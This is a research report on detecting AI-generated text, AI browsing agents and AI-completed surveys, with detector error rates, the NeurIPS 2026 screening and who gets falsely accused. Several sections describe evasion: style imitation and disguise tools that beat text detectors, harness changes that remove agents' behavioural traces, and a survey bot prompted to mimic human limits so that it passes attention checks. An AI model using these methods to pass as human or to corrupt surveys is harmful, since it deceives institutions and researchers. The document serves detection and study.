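Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detector, but schools, journals and publishers usually buy detection as a service from a company. The company has to keep up with new models, and it decides how much machine editing makes a text count as machine-written.

### How the detectors work

Early tools measured perplexity and burstiness, according to *AI坐上文本裁判席，真的靠谱吗* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. Burstiness is the variation within a text, such as in sentence length or predictability. If two essays have the same average perplexity, one that is about equally predictable throughout looks more machine-made than one that mixes stock phrases with surprising ones. Scholars with a strict style and people writing in a second language also tend to write predictably, so these tools often wrongly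 flagged their work as machine-generated.

*Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) reports that detectors can also mistake famous documents, such as the Declaration of Independence, for machine-generated text, because language models have trained on these documents and can predict their wording.

Pangram's detector is a neural network and doesn't use perplexity. The company trains it on human texts and machine-written counterparts called mirrors. A language model writes each mirror to closely match the content of a human text, so the network can't tell them apart by topic and has to learn differences in how people and models write.

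For the 2024 version, Pangram had about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier. Mirroring every one would have cost too much, and the network would have learned little from it because most pairs are easy to tell apart after a few examples. The company instead trained a first version on part of the collection, ran it on the rest and picked out the human texts it wrongly flagged as machine-written. It then had models write mirrors of those texts, added both to the training data and retrained the network. This procedure, called hard negative mining, concentrates training on the human writing that most resembles a model's.

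The procedure depends on having the right kinds of human text. When Emi and Spero kept all email out of the training data, the detector wrongly flagged 0.8% of the emails in an archive from the energy company Enron. After they retrained it on most of the archive, it made no errors on the 1,000 emails they had held back.

Pangram 4, released in 2026, is six times as large as its predecessor. In the company's own tests, it caught 99.66% of machine text and wrongly flagged 0.0041% of human text, or about one document in 24,000, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026). Independent evidence supports the low false positive rate. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period when machine text should have been rare.

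The claim about catching machine text holds in fewer settings. The same study found that Pangram 4 missed 29% of machine texts in languages other than English. When Huang and colleagues set its threshold to flag one human passage in a thousand, it caught 66% of machine passages in scientific text full of mathematics.

### Tests with ordinary prompts

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors and a free one on 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020. The passages included news, blogs, novels, résumés and two kinds of customer review. Four language models each wrote a counterpart to every passage. The table shows each detector's worst result in any category.

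| Detector | Highest false positive rate for any genre | Highest miss rate for any genre and model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Originality.ai | 2.2% | 4.5% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 7.0% |
| RoBERTa (free, trained on GPT-2 text) | 77.8% | 51.0% |

Pangram's two worst results came from restaurant reviews, which are short. On novels and résumés it made no errors. These figures somewhat overstate every detector's accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each genre using the same passages they tested. Pangram's thresholds ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels, and an ordinary user would not know to change them. But when they used fixed thresholds, Pangram still made almost no errors on medium and long passages.

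Jabarian and Imas suggested that an institution set a policy cap, the highest false positive rate it will accept, and then adjust the detector's threshold to stay within it. Only Pangram could meet a cap of 0.5% without losing much of its ability to catch machine text. They did not expect their results to last, and recommended regular public audits similar to bank stress tests.

Detectors' results on ordinary machine text have largely lasted so far. In *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), Pangram 4.1 caught about 97% of fully machine-generated texts and flagged none of 9,687 human ones. One of the researchers works for Pangram. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon did equally well, with one false positive, when simply asked who wrote each text. Such models may come to compete seriously with commercial detectors. At list prices, checking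 1,000 documents of average length cost $376 with Pangram and $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which was about as accurate.

### Asking a model to imitate someone

Jabarian and Imas told the models to keep the substance of each passage but not its wording or its specifically human features. The research group Epoch AI tested the opposite request in the summer of 2026. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words, all published before 2022, by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. It then showed a model five passages by one author and asked for a new piece in the same style, on any subject. It also used a plain prompt, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", to ask the same model for a second piece on that subject.

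Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each imitated every author and also wrote plain texts on matching subjects, for a total of 297 texts of each kind. Epoch AI removed titles and headings so that the detectors had to judge the prose.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain machine texts missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) | 25 of 99 (25%) |
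| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) | 24 of 99 (24%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) | 29 of 99 (29%) |

Zero false positives in 495 passages is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 0.6%, or more if passages by the same author tend to be classified the same way. It can't confirm the much lower rates that Pangram claims. Originality.ai wrongly flagged about 10% of the fiction passages, which made up 16 of its 19 false positives.

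Epoch AI counted a text as caught only if the detector labelled it fully machine-written. Pangram and GPTZero can also label a text "mixed", meaning written partly by a human and partly by a machine. If "mixed" labels had also counted, Pangram would have missed 6.1% of the imitations and GPTZero 8.8%.

Pangram missed only one imitation of fiction, GPTZero two and Originality.ai five. Scientific texts were hard to detect only when the model had five real examples to follow. Without them, each detector missed at most one of 99 texts. Perhaps the examples show the model the conventions of a research field, which leave little room for its own habits. Gemini was especially successful, with Pangram missing 16 of its 33 scientific imitations. However, that is a small sample, and GPT-5.5 was the hardest model for Originality.ai to detect.

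Since the generator and the subject stayed the same, the losses must come from the change in prompt. The detectors seem to rely heavily on the style that a tuned model uses by default. This fits the low flag rates for base models' text that Anand and colleagues and *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) both reported. In the study by Desai and colleagues, default styles were distinctive enough that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the company behind 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

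Even so, the detectors caught more than four in five imitations. Either the models could not fully suppress their default style, or the detectors also respond to something other than style. Epoch AI did not train a detector on imitations, so its test does not show whether the missed texts carried a different trace or just a weaker one.

*Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, suggests that when models alter text in various ways to avoid detection, they remove the features that standard detectors look for but leave other stylistic habits in place. Standard detectors did badly on the altered text, but detectors that compare writing styles and learn from only a few examples still recognised it reliably, even when the generator had been trained to avoid detection.

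The researchers then built a rewriting system to evade detection and match particular human styles. It evaded every detector they tried on single texts, including those based on style. Human and machine writing became distinguishable again as they examined more documents together, which the counting argument of Chakraborty and colleagues predicts.

### The NeurIPS 2026 screening

In 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS required papers in its position paper track, which argue for a point of view, to be substantially written by people. Authors could use AI for minor changes such as copy-editing, and had to declare how they had used it. NeurIPS (2026) announced on 2 June that it was rejecting 178 of the 969 submissions (18.4%) after screening them with Pangram 3.3.2. It asked authors for evidence that another 123 submissions had followed the rule.

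Pangram divides a paper into windows, normally of 250 to 350 words, and flags a window if it estimates the probability that the text is machine-generated to be above 0.75. A paper's score is the percentage of its windows that Pangram flags. Pangram flagged every window in 28.2% of the submissions.

The organisers first checked whether the detector could be at fault. They ran Pangram on 159 papers from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on the social effects of computing whose papers resemble position papers. These papers predate ChatGPT, and none scored 50% or more. If human-written position papers score similarly, at most about 2% of them would reach 50%, or some 18 of the 969 submissions. Most of the high scores must therefore reflect use of language models, but the organisers still had to find out whether that use broke their rule.

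A long window may contain only a little machine text, so the researchers switched to windows of about 100 words. This made the screening more cautious. Ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT all scored 100% with the normal windows, but only seven reached 90% with the shorter ones. Among the submissions, the share scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

The organisers also had GPT-5.5 edit passages from ten of the FAccT papers in different ways. Pangram flagged none of the edits that the policy permits, and it flagged the clearly forbidden uses, such as generating a passage from a one-sentence plan. With only ten passages, though, the true rate of flags for a permitted edit could be as high as 26%. They then applied these rules:

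| Score | Further condition | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | 77 | Rejection |
| At least 80% | An author had several single-author submissions, at least one scoring this high, or another rejected paper | 79 | Rejection |
| At least 50% | The authors declared no AI use or gave no declaration | 22 | Rejection |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Request for evidence |

A share of 12.7% is about 123 papers, far more than the 77 in the first row. The other papers that scored at least 90% may be among the 79 in the second row.

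Authors in the last group had until 15 June to supply a version history showing the paper before and after the main AI edits. They also had to show that AI had added no new substance and that people had checked the result. Decisions on the other 178 papers normally could not be appealed. The organisers argued that the research community shouldn't have to distinguish careful AI users from careless ones, and that authors who use AI extensively should keep records.

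The rejections drew objections about circular reasoning, false positives and the use of a closed-source tool, according to Machine Heart's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated*. The circularity is clearest in the third rule, which counted a declaration of no AI use against an author once Pangram had flagged half the paper. An honest author whom Pangram had wrongly flagged would make the same declaration, while an author with the same score who admitted using AI could avoid rejection. The second rule has a similar weakness, because a natural style that triggers false positives will probably do so in every paper the author submits, so a second flag adds less evidence than it seems to.

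These objections apply to individual cases and don't undermine the overall finding of widespread AI use. Detection also depended on which model an author used, since the same version of Pangram missed many rewrites by some newer models in Nakajima and Mizuno's tests.

### Edited text

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, obtained much higher flag rates for edited text than NeurIPS did. They had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Neither Pangram 3.2 nor GPTZero flagged any of the 306 originals from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram flagged 64% of the edited versions and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, some of which may already have contained machine editing, Pangram flagged 80% of the edited versions and GPTZero 49%.

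Karr and colleagues use these edits to represent honest assistance that guidelines allow, but their prompt went beyond that. They told the model to make at least some changes and to make the prose sound more human, and they didn't limit it to grammar. NeurIPS would probably have treated many of the edited texts as borderline. Both studies can therefore be right about the detector, which may flag a general rewrite but not proofreading.

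Pangram also flagged 97% of new abstracts that the model wrote from the article without seeing the original abstract. A flag alone can't show whether a model polished an author's draft or wrote the whole abstract.

Karr and colleagues then ran the texts through a commercial tool that disguises machine writing. Pangram and GPTZero flagged fewer than 4% of the disguised machine texts, so writers who openly had their prose polished were at greater risk of being flagged than those who disguised machine text. Pangram reports that version 4 catches 98.83% of texts disguised with 13 common tools. If independent tests confirm that figure, retraining has restored most of the lost ability to detect disguised text.

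Part of the disagreement about edited text is over definitions. Desai and colleagues point out that many test collections count a text as machine-written if a model has edited it at all. In one collection, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only when the changes exceed a threshold. A detector that labels a lightly edited essay human-written can therefore be wrong by one definition and right by the other.

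People also misread the percentages. Science and Technology Daily reports that *Nature* tested Pangram's detector on an article by Elena Vicario, research integrity director of the publisher Frontiers. Vicario had written the draft, used AI to polish it and then edited it again. An older version of Pangram scored it as 100% AI, and Pangram 4 as 96%. The company replied that such a score combines verdicts on separate segments and doesn't mean AI wrote that share of the words. *Nature* also found that a passage could get a different score on its own than within the whole article.

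Treating every "mixed" label as proof of AI use is risky. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays from before ChatGPT. Both had very low false positive rates when only the "AI" label counted as a detection. Pangram's rate was much higher when "mixed" counted too, and GPTZero's rose about tenfold when the researchers also accepted its less confident verdicts.

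### Who is wrongly accused

Early concern about bias in detectors centred on people writing in a second language. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested several detectors on 91 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and found that the detectors were consistently biased against these writers. GPTZero responded that October with an updated model and a post in which it called the bias an outdated narrative. Emi and Spero report that the updated model still flagged 7.7% of the essays, or 1.1% if "possible AI content" results are excluded.

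Pangram flagged none of the 91, which by itself is compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 3%. Emi and Spero also tested much larger collections, and found no false positives among 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English and a rate of 0.09% among 5,600 by students at Asian universities. In a later reply to the criticism, Pangram gives an overall rate of 0.032% for non-native writers, or about three essays in 10,000, which is roughly three times its general rate of 0.01%. These figures come from the company itself, but they suggest that training on suitable human texts can remove most of the bias that perplexity caused.

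*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that Pangram's own description of version 4.1 excludes AI translations from the texts the detector is meant to judge. If a researcher writes a paper in Korean and has a model translate it, the detector may therefore flag the paper, but the flag isn't evidence of who came up with the ideas.

The false positive rate also varies with the kind of text. In *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the company reports rates of 0.49% for poetry and 0.02% for English academic writing. It warns that lists, manuals, reference sections and dense equations are also more likely to cause errors.

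Differences between academic fields are harder to interpret. In the study by Karr and colleagues, Pangram flagged 27% of the original theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and 2% of those in chemistry. The study links high scores to long words and academic vocabulary. But Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, so the field's style can't easily explain the recent figure. Theologians may have used language models more. There is better evidence that the detector is more sensitive in some fields, because after the same editing it flagged 92% of recent theology abstracts and 70% of those in computer science.

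A detector's low error rate can't settle a dispute about one text, because the base rate of AI-generated text matters too. In October 2026 the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize with a story that Pangram flagged as almost entirely AI-generated. Kundizeza says the story is "entirely my work", according to The Week's *Pangram* (2026). The publisher Hachette cancelled the American edition of Mia Ballard's novel *Shy Girl* after Pangram rated it 78% AI-generated, although Ballard denied using AI to write it. Sometimes further inquiry settles the matter. When the American Association for Cancer Research questioned a peer reviewer whose report Pangram had flagged, the reviewer admitted using AI.

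The University of Florida (2026) reports that a paper presented at a 2026 IEEE security conference called commercial detectors "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts". Masrour and colleagues acknowledge that false accusations can cause serious harm. Pangram advises institutions to look at drafts, notes and revision histories as well as the detector's score.

Most of the low false positive rates were measured on texts written before ChatGPT, because researchers can be sure that people wrote them. Such texts can't be used to measure how often detectors flag the writing of people who have since picked up a chatbot's habits. According to The Week, the journalist Alex Kirshner worries about having picked up such habits, and now runs articles through Pangram before publication and rewrites original sentences to avoid being flagged. Testing for this effect would require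 new texts that researchers had watched people write.

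## AI agents that browse websites

Text detectors analyse only the finished text, but a website can also record how a visitor typed it. This helps websites detect AI agents that book flights, shop or post messages on a user's behalf. At each step, a language model reads the page, as a screenshot or as code, and chooses an action. The surrounding software, called the harness, then carries out the action in a real web browser. Because people use the same browsers, these agents can be harder to recognise than older automated visitors.

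### What a website can record

Browser attributes, such as screen size, time zone, fonts and number of processor cores, describe the visitor's software and computer. A script on the page can read them and combine them into a browser fingerprint. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) found that ChatGPT Agent, which runs on remote servers, always reported 13 cores and a single font, Calibri. Even when it reported running on a Mac, it pasted text with Ctrl+V, which is not the Mac shortcut.

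With every request, the browser lists the encryption methods it supports in order of preference and sends headers that name the browser and the user's language. In *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), 93% of requests from an agent called AutoGen had headers with conflicting information about which browser had sent them. Four of the six agents in that study almost never sent a language preference.

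A website can collect behavioural traces with a script that logs the time of every key press, key release, pointer movement, click and scroll. It can then calculate how long each key stayed down, how much the pointer's path curved and how long the visitor paused between actions. Survey platforms look for similar signals.

### Seven agents and 56 students

Wang and colleagues built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, buying keyboards and replying to a forum thread. They ran seven agents 1,000 times each. Five were commercial (ChatGPT Agent, Atlas, Claude for Chrome, Comet and Manus) and two were open-source (Browser Use and Skyvern). Fifty-six undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, producing 546 sessions.

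The researchers calculated 418 browser features and 50 behavioural features for each session. They trained classifiers on 80% of the sessions to identify each visitor as human or as a particular agent, and tested them on the rest. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the eight kinds of visitor, where 1 is perfect.

| Features | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Browser | 0.822 |
| Behavioural | 0.9994 |
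| Both | 1.000 |

The behavioural score is consistent with a single error in about 1,500 test sessions. The browser classifier mainly confused Atlas, Browser Use and Claude, which had identical browser fingerprints on the researchers' Mac. An agent running on a user's own computer largely reports that computer's attributes, so these features reveal more about the machine than about who controls it.

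The most useful behavioural feature was whether the visitor pasted text. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet all did so instead of typing. Claude normally filled in a field without any keystrokes, but typed when the forum task told it to. The agents that typed did so much faster than the students:

| Visitor | Average time between keys | Average time a key stayed down |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 120.4 ms | 97.5 ms |
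| Skyvern | 9.5 ms | 11.3 ms |
| Browser Use | 5.3 ms | 10.2 ms |
| Manus | 1.4 ms | 52.9 ms |
| Claude, when told to type | 0.6 ms | 0.9 ms |

Claude typed fast enough to enter a 300-character reply in about half a second. Manus held its keys down for a more plausible time, but its hold times had a standard deviation of only 0.5 ms, compared with 27 ms for the students.

Pointer movement also distinguished agents from people. Students moved the pointer continuously across the page, while agents jumped straight to the target and clicked. Scrolling distinguished them less clearly. The agents scrolled in sudden jumps, but ChatGPT Agent's scrolls covered more distance and took more time, on average, than the students' did.

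### People and tasks outside the test

The near-perfect scores are weak evidence of how often the classifier would mistake people for agents on a real website. The test data included about 109 human sessions, and making no errors on them is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 2.7%. At that rate, a site with 10,000 visits, 100 of them by agents, could flag about 270 human visits along with the 100 by agents. The uncertainty is greater because each student contributed several sessions. If some of a student's sessions were in the training data and others in the test data, the classifier may have identified the student's computer rather than human behaviour.

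Undergraduates at one university are also a narrow sample. People who use a password manager can fill a field without typing, and people who navigate by keyboard may hardly move the pointer. A detector trained on these students could mistake either group for agents.

The behavioural traces also depended on the task. When Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 score fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for flights. Mistaking one agent for another counted as an error, so these scores don't show how many agents would have passed as human. Adding browser features raised the scores to at least 0.93, but the agents had run on the same machines in every task, while a classifier on a real website would have to work on agents running on unfamiliar computers.

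A website that wants to stop an agent during its visit also has to detect it quickly. The behavioural classifier needed about three minutes of activity to reach its full accuracy, and most agents had finished by then. With both sets of features, about one minute was enough.

### The comparison with Cloudflare

Wang and colleagues also turned on the AI-bot controls in Cloudflare's free service, which protects websites from unwanted traffic. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents completed their tasks. Manus is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so the service probably recognised it because it identified itself. Some agents identify themselves by signing their requests, but this is voluntary.

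FP-Agent, the researchers' classifier, detected all seven agents, but it had an easier task than Cloudflare's service. The researchers had trained it on those same agents and on their own site, while Cloudflare's service has to work on many sites without blocking customers. Still, the test shows that a website relying on the free controls would have let most of these agents through.

Cloudflare has since introduced a tool that collects behavioural traces throughout a visit. Elmore and Wolters write in *Introducing Precursor* that it records pointer movement, typing rhythm and changes of focus, but not which keys the visitor presses. It also checks whether these records are consistent, for example whether keystrokes occur only while a text field is selected. The announcement gives no accuracy figures.

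### Recognising the model behind an agent

Each commercial agent in FP-Agent combines a model with its own harness, so the results don't show which of the two the classifier recognised. Kang and colleagues isolated the harness's effect by running three open-source harnesses, AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, with the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. A classifier using behavioural features told the three apart without error, so agents can be distinguished by their harness alone.

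The study also included agents based on Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Their network data were so alike that a classifier using only encryption features never identified Gemini, but behavioural features distinguished all three without error. Each agent had only 30 runs, however, so its true miss rate could be as high as about 10%. The human network data are weaker evidence because all 30 participants used the researchers' laptop.

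Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, instead kept the harness fixed and changed the model. They had 14 models answer questions on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon through the Midscene.js harness, while a script recorded their clicks, scrolls, keystrokes and timing. A classifier identified the model with an average F1 score of 0.73 to 0.79 on the four sets of tasks, where guessing would give about 0.07. The highest score for any single model was 0.97. Models can therefore also be identified from their behaviour, though less reliably than harnesses were in the other two studies.

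A model's trace changes when it runs in a different harness. The researchers repeated the experiment with six of the models in another harness, Browser Use. The table gives the F1 scores for the Wikipedia questions, where guessing would score about 0.17.

| Harness in the training data | Tested on Midscene.js | Tested on Browser Use |
|---|---|---|
| Midscene.js | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Browser Use | 0.10 | 0.80 |
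| Both | 0.75 | 0.78 |

A change of harness made the classifier useless, but training on both harnesses restored most of its accuracy because the agents still left a detectable trace, though a different one. Similarly, when the researchers prescribed a fixed browsing procedure for a shopping task, the F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.44, then rose to 0.96 after retraining. Random delays between actions also reduced the classifier's performance until the researchers retrained it.

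Timing, especially how much a model's pauses varied, contributed most to identification, so the classifier may have been recognising the servers rather than the models. To check, Lugoloobi and colleagues ran three open models on two different serving programs. A classifier trained on one program scored 0.83 to 0.84 on the other, and at least 0.70 without timing features. Guessing would score 0.33. They did not vary the hardware or its location, so part of the timing pattern may still come from the servers, particularly for commercial models.

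More capable models were not generally harder to identify. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of one set of questions correctly and was identified with an F1 score of 0.69, compared with 63% and 0.97 for Qwen3.5-27B. But across all 14 models, the correlation between accuracy and F1 score was only 0.14, though 14 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. A website would also get visits from models that its classifier had not been trained on. Most of these could be detected as unfamiliar with an AUROC above 0.60, but 0.60 is too low to be of much practical use.

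### Why a software update could remove the traces

The model decides what to click or type, and the harness turns that decision into browser events, usually in the way that is simplest to program. Pasting a sentence takes one command, while typing it convincingly requires separate timing for every key. Moving the pointer gradually to a button takes extra work and doesn't help complete the task. Pointer jumps and very short key presses therefore reflect what developers found convenient and aren't evidence of a limit in the model.

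The open-source agents' code supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues measured a delay of 9.5 ms between Skyvern's keystrokes and found that its developers had set it to 10 ms. Browser Use had a programmed delay of 18 ms, but the website recorded an average of 5.3 ms, probably because the browser processed the keystrokes in bursts. An instruction can also change an agent's trace, as Claude's switch to typing shows.

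Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, tested the explanation more directly. They recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a browser through Playwright, a widely used automation program. Two features were enough to detect the agent: how often pointer movements were reported and how much the length of clicks varied. Both depend on how Playwright produces events, which differs from how a physical mouse does. The researchers had expected Claude's pauses for thought, followed by bursts of action, to reveal it, but they missed no agents when they removed all the features designed to capture this rhythm.

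Playwright's events can distinguish an agent from a person, but not one model from another when both work through Playwright. To tell such models apart, a classifier has to rely on differences such as how long each takes to act, which is consistent with the importance of pauses in Lugoloobi and colleagues' results.

Choudhary and colleagues also tested detectors that had not been trained on agents. They trained four classifiers on data from people and simulated older bots, then ran them on the Claude sessions. Three classified between 30% and 39% of the sessions as human, while the fourth classified none as human. After the researchers added agents to the training data as a separate category, the classifiers they retrained detected every agent session. Retraining clearly restored detection here, but this result covers a single agent. The human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs with a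 mouse, although detection remained perfect without the features most closely tied to that task.

Retraining can help a classifier when a new harness changes an agent's traces, but not when developers have removed them. If a harness produced pointer movements and keystrokes with the same distribution as people's, only the model's choices and pauses would be left to detect. None of these studies tested a classifier on a later release of the same agent, so they don't show how soon such changes might come. Wang and colleagues fixed the versions of the two open-source agents but could not fix those of the commercial ones, and ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint changed during data collection. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026), a stress test of bot defences, found that an agent with changes to both its browser and its behaviour evaded every check in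 the benchmark. Either change alone left the agent detectable, and the timing between actions remained a possible signal.

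## AI-completed surveys and online experiments

Researchers who study opinions and behaviour often pay people a dollar or two to answer questions online. They recruit participants through platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and never see who is answering. For two decades they treated careful, coherent answers as good data, according to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*. An AI agent that answers coherently undermines that rule, regardless of how it types or moves the pointer.

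### Why attention checks stopped working

An attention check is a question with an obvious right answer, such as an instruction to choose "disagree" on a particular line. Researchers designed these checks to catch people who click without reading and simple programs that answer at random. A program that picks randomly among five options passes one check a fifth of the time and three in a row less than 1% of the time. A language model processes the wording, so it can pass as easily as an attentive person.

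*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) presents a program that answers surveys by itself. For each survey, the program drew an age, education, income, home state and party at random, in roughly the proportions found in the US population. It gave this profile to OpenAI's o4-mini, along with a general prompt of about 500 words and all the answers so far, which kept later answers consistent with earlier ones. For example, one 88-year-old persona reported having had three children but spending no time at their sporting events, because they were grown up. The program answered 20 attention checks as each of 300 personas and made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%.

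Some researchers instead ask "reverse shibboleth" questions, which a language model can answer and most people can't. In *How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys*, Martherus, Podkul and colleagues (2025) had Operator, an early OpenAI agent, complete 100 surveys in March and April 2025. Operator passed every attention check, but in all but three surveys it wrote a working program in Fortran, an old programming language. Westwood's prompt told the model to imitate human limitations, and the model declined 97.7% of such tasks. New instructions therefore removed this trace, much as sample passages helped models to hide their default style in Epoch AI's test. But Westwood developed the prompt using these same questions, though not the attention checks, so the model may decline unfamiliar questions of this kind less often.

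Harder questions are an imperfect remedy because they can exclude people with less education or a different first language. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, and more than 16% failed some of the tests.

Westwood's program still left statistical traces. It named 74.8% of US state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for typical respondents. On a questionnaire about enjoying mental effort, its answers had an internal consistency of 0.99, where 1 means answers to all the items rise and fall together perfectly. When asked for a ZIP code, Operator gave one of three codes from famous places (Beverly Hills, Manhattan and central Los Angeles) more than 80% of the time.

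These traces are easiest to see in a sample made up mostly of agents, since a single respondent from Beverly Hills is unremarkable. But distorting a close poll would take only a few agents. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 biased responses could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election. The polls averaged about 1,600 respondents, and in a sample that size a two-point lead is only 32 people.

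### Assisted answers, single surveys and whole panels

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that people debating AI-completed surveys confuse three cases. In the first, a person takes a survey and asks a chatbot for help with some answers. In the second, a person gives an agent the link to one survey to complete. In the third, an agent operates on a panel, the pool of registered participants that a platform maintains, and finds and completes surveys without human involvement.

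An agent on a panel has to answer questions well and also keep its account from being flagged. Platforms such as Prolific keep a history of each account, check devices and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. Westwood's experiment showed that a program could complete a survey, but did not test whether it could register, receive invitations and remain undetected for months. Westwood acknowledges that an attacker would have to create accounts and get them into samples.

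Rothschild and colleagues also object that others can't verify the main claims because Westwood withheld the code. This is only partly fair, since Westwood published the code that generates the answers and withheld the scripts that enter them into a survey website. Other researchers can repeat the attention-check experiment, but they can't easily test how human the program's typing and pointer movements look. The 99.8% pass rate doesn't measure this either, because Westwood generated those answers without the slower part of the program that imitates a person at a keyboard.

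A Prolific employee and a former adviser to the company co-wrote the reply. The journal *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply in May 2026.

### How common agents are

Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, looked for AI agents among 5,200 respondents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reported that a detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers, but about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, MTurk. The study's current abstract describes 13 samples from 10 platforms, with rates of 11% to 16% for MTurk and at most 1% for every other platform.

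Even the flagged responses may not have come from language models. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while three AI chatbots the researchers ran on the same survey did better than people on nearly all measures. Andrew Gordon, the lead author, thinks the flagged responses came from the crude scripts that have troubled MTurk for years.

Prolific funded the study, employs Gordon and one other author, and developed the detection tool. Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate, told Retraction Watch that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and that nobody could verify it, because outside researchers had no access to the tool. Gordon pointed to a pilot test in which the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by agents and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. The academic authors said Prolific had not paid them. Natalia Pinzón, an outside researcher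 who studies survey fraud, called the work "rigorous".

The low share of flags on most platforms is good evidence that the tool rarely flags human respondents. It is harder to know how many agents it misses, because the pilot covered only five agents, one of them built by Prolific, with 25 surveys each. A fraudster could use a different agent, and outsiders can't test the tool on other agents without access to it.

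Zhang and colleagues provide an independent comparison with published tests. They selected five tests that more than 40% of commercial agents failed, compared with fewer than 2% of people tested in person. The most effective test checked for unnatural typing and pasting. Others included a multi-part reverse shibboleth and instructions in transparent text that only a program would read.

| Respondents | Number | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five tests |
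|---|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

Both studies found by far the most suspicious responses on MTurk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. Their results for the other platforms differ, probably in part because they measured different things. Gordon's main test examined the software environment in which a survey runs, while a person who pastes an answer from a chatbot can fail Zhang's typing test. The people tested in person had research assistants nearby and little opportunity to paste chatbot answers, so the false positive rate may be higher than 2.4% for people at home.

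The failure rates are therefore not estimates of how many respondents are agents. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026), a commentary on the study, nevertheless treats them as evidence of "significant penetration of AI bots in all major online survey platforms". The difference in failure rate between Prolific respondents and the people tested in person was not statistically significant.

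Zhang and colleagues also asked whether better agents could have escaped detection. Six agents that independent experts built without seeing the survey failed the tests every time. A seventh, whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them, was never caught, although the designer did not try to evade one of the five. This agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to earn a $1 payment. Westwood had estimated a cost of about five cents per survey, so most of the expense seems to come from avoiding detection. Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect this expense to protect surveys less as agents become cheaper, and warn that every published set of tests shows fraudsters what to suppress.

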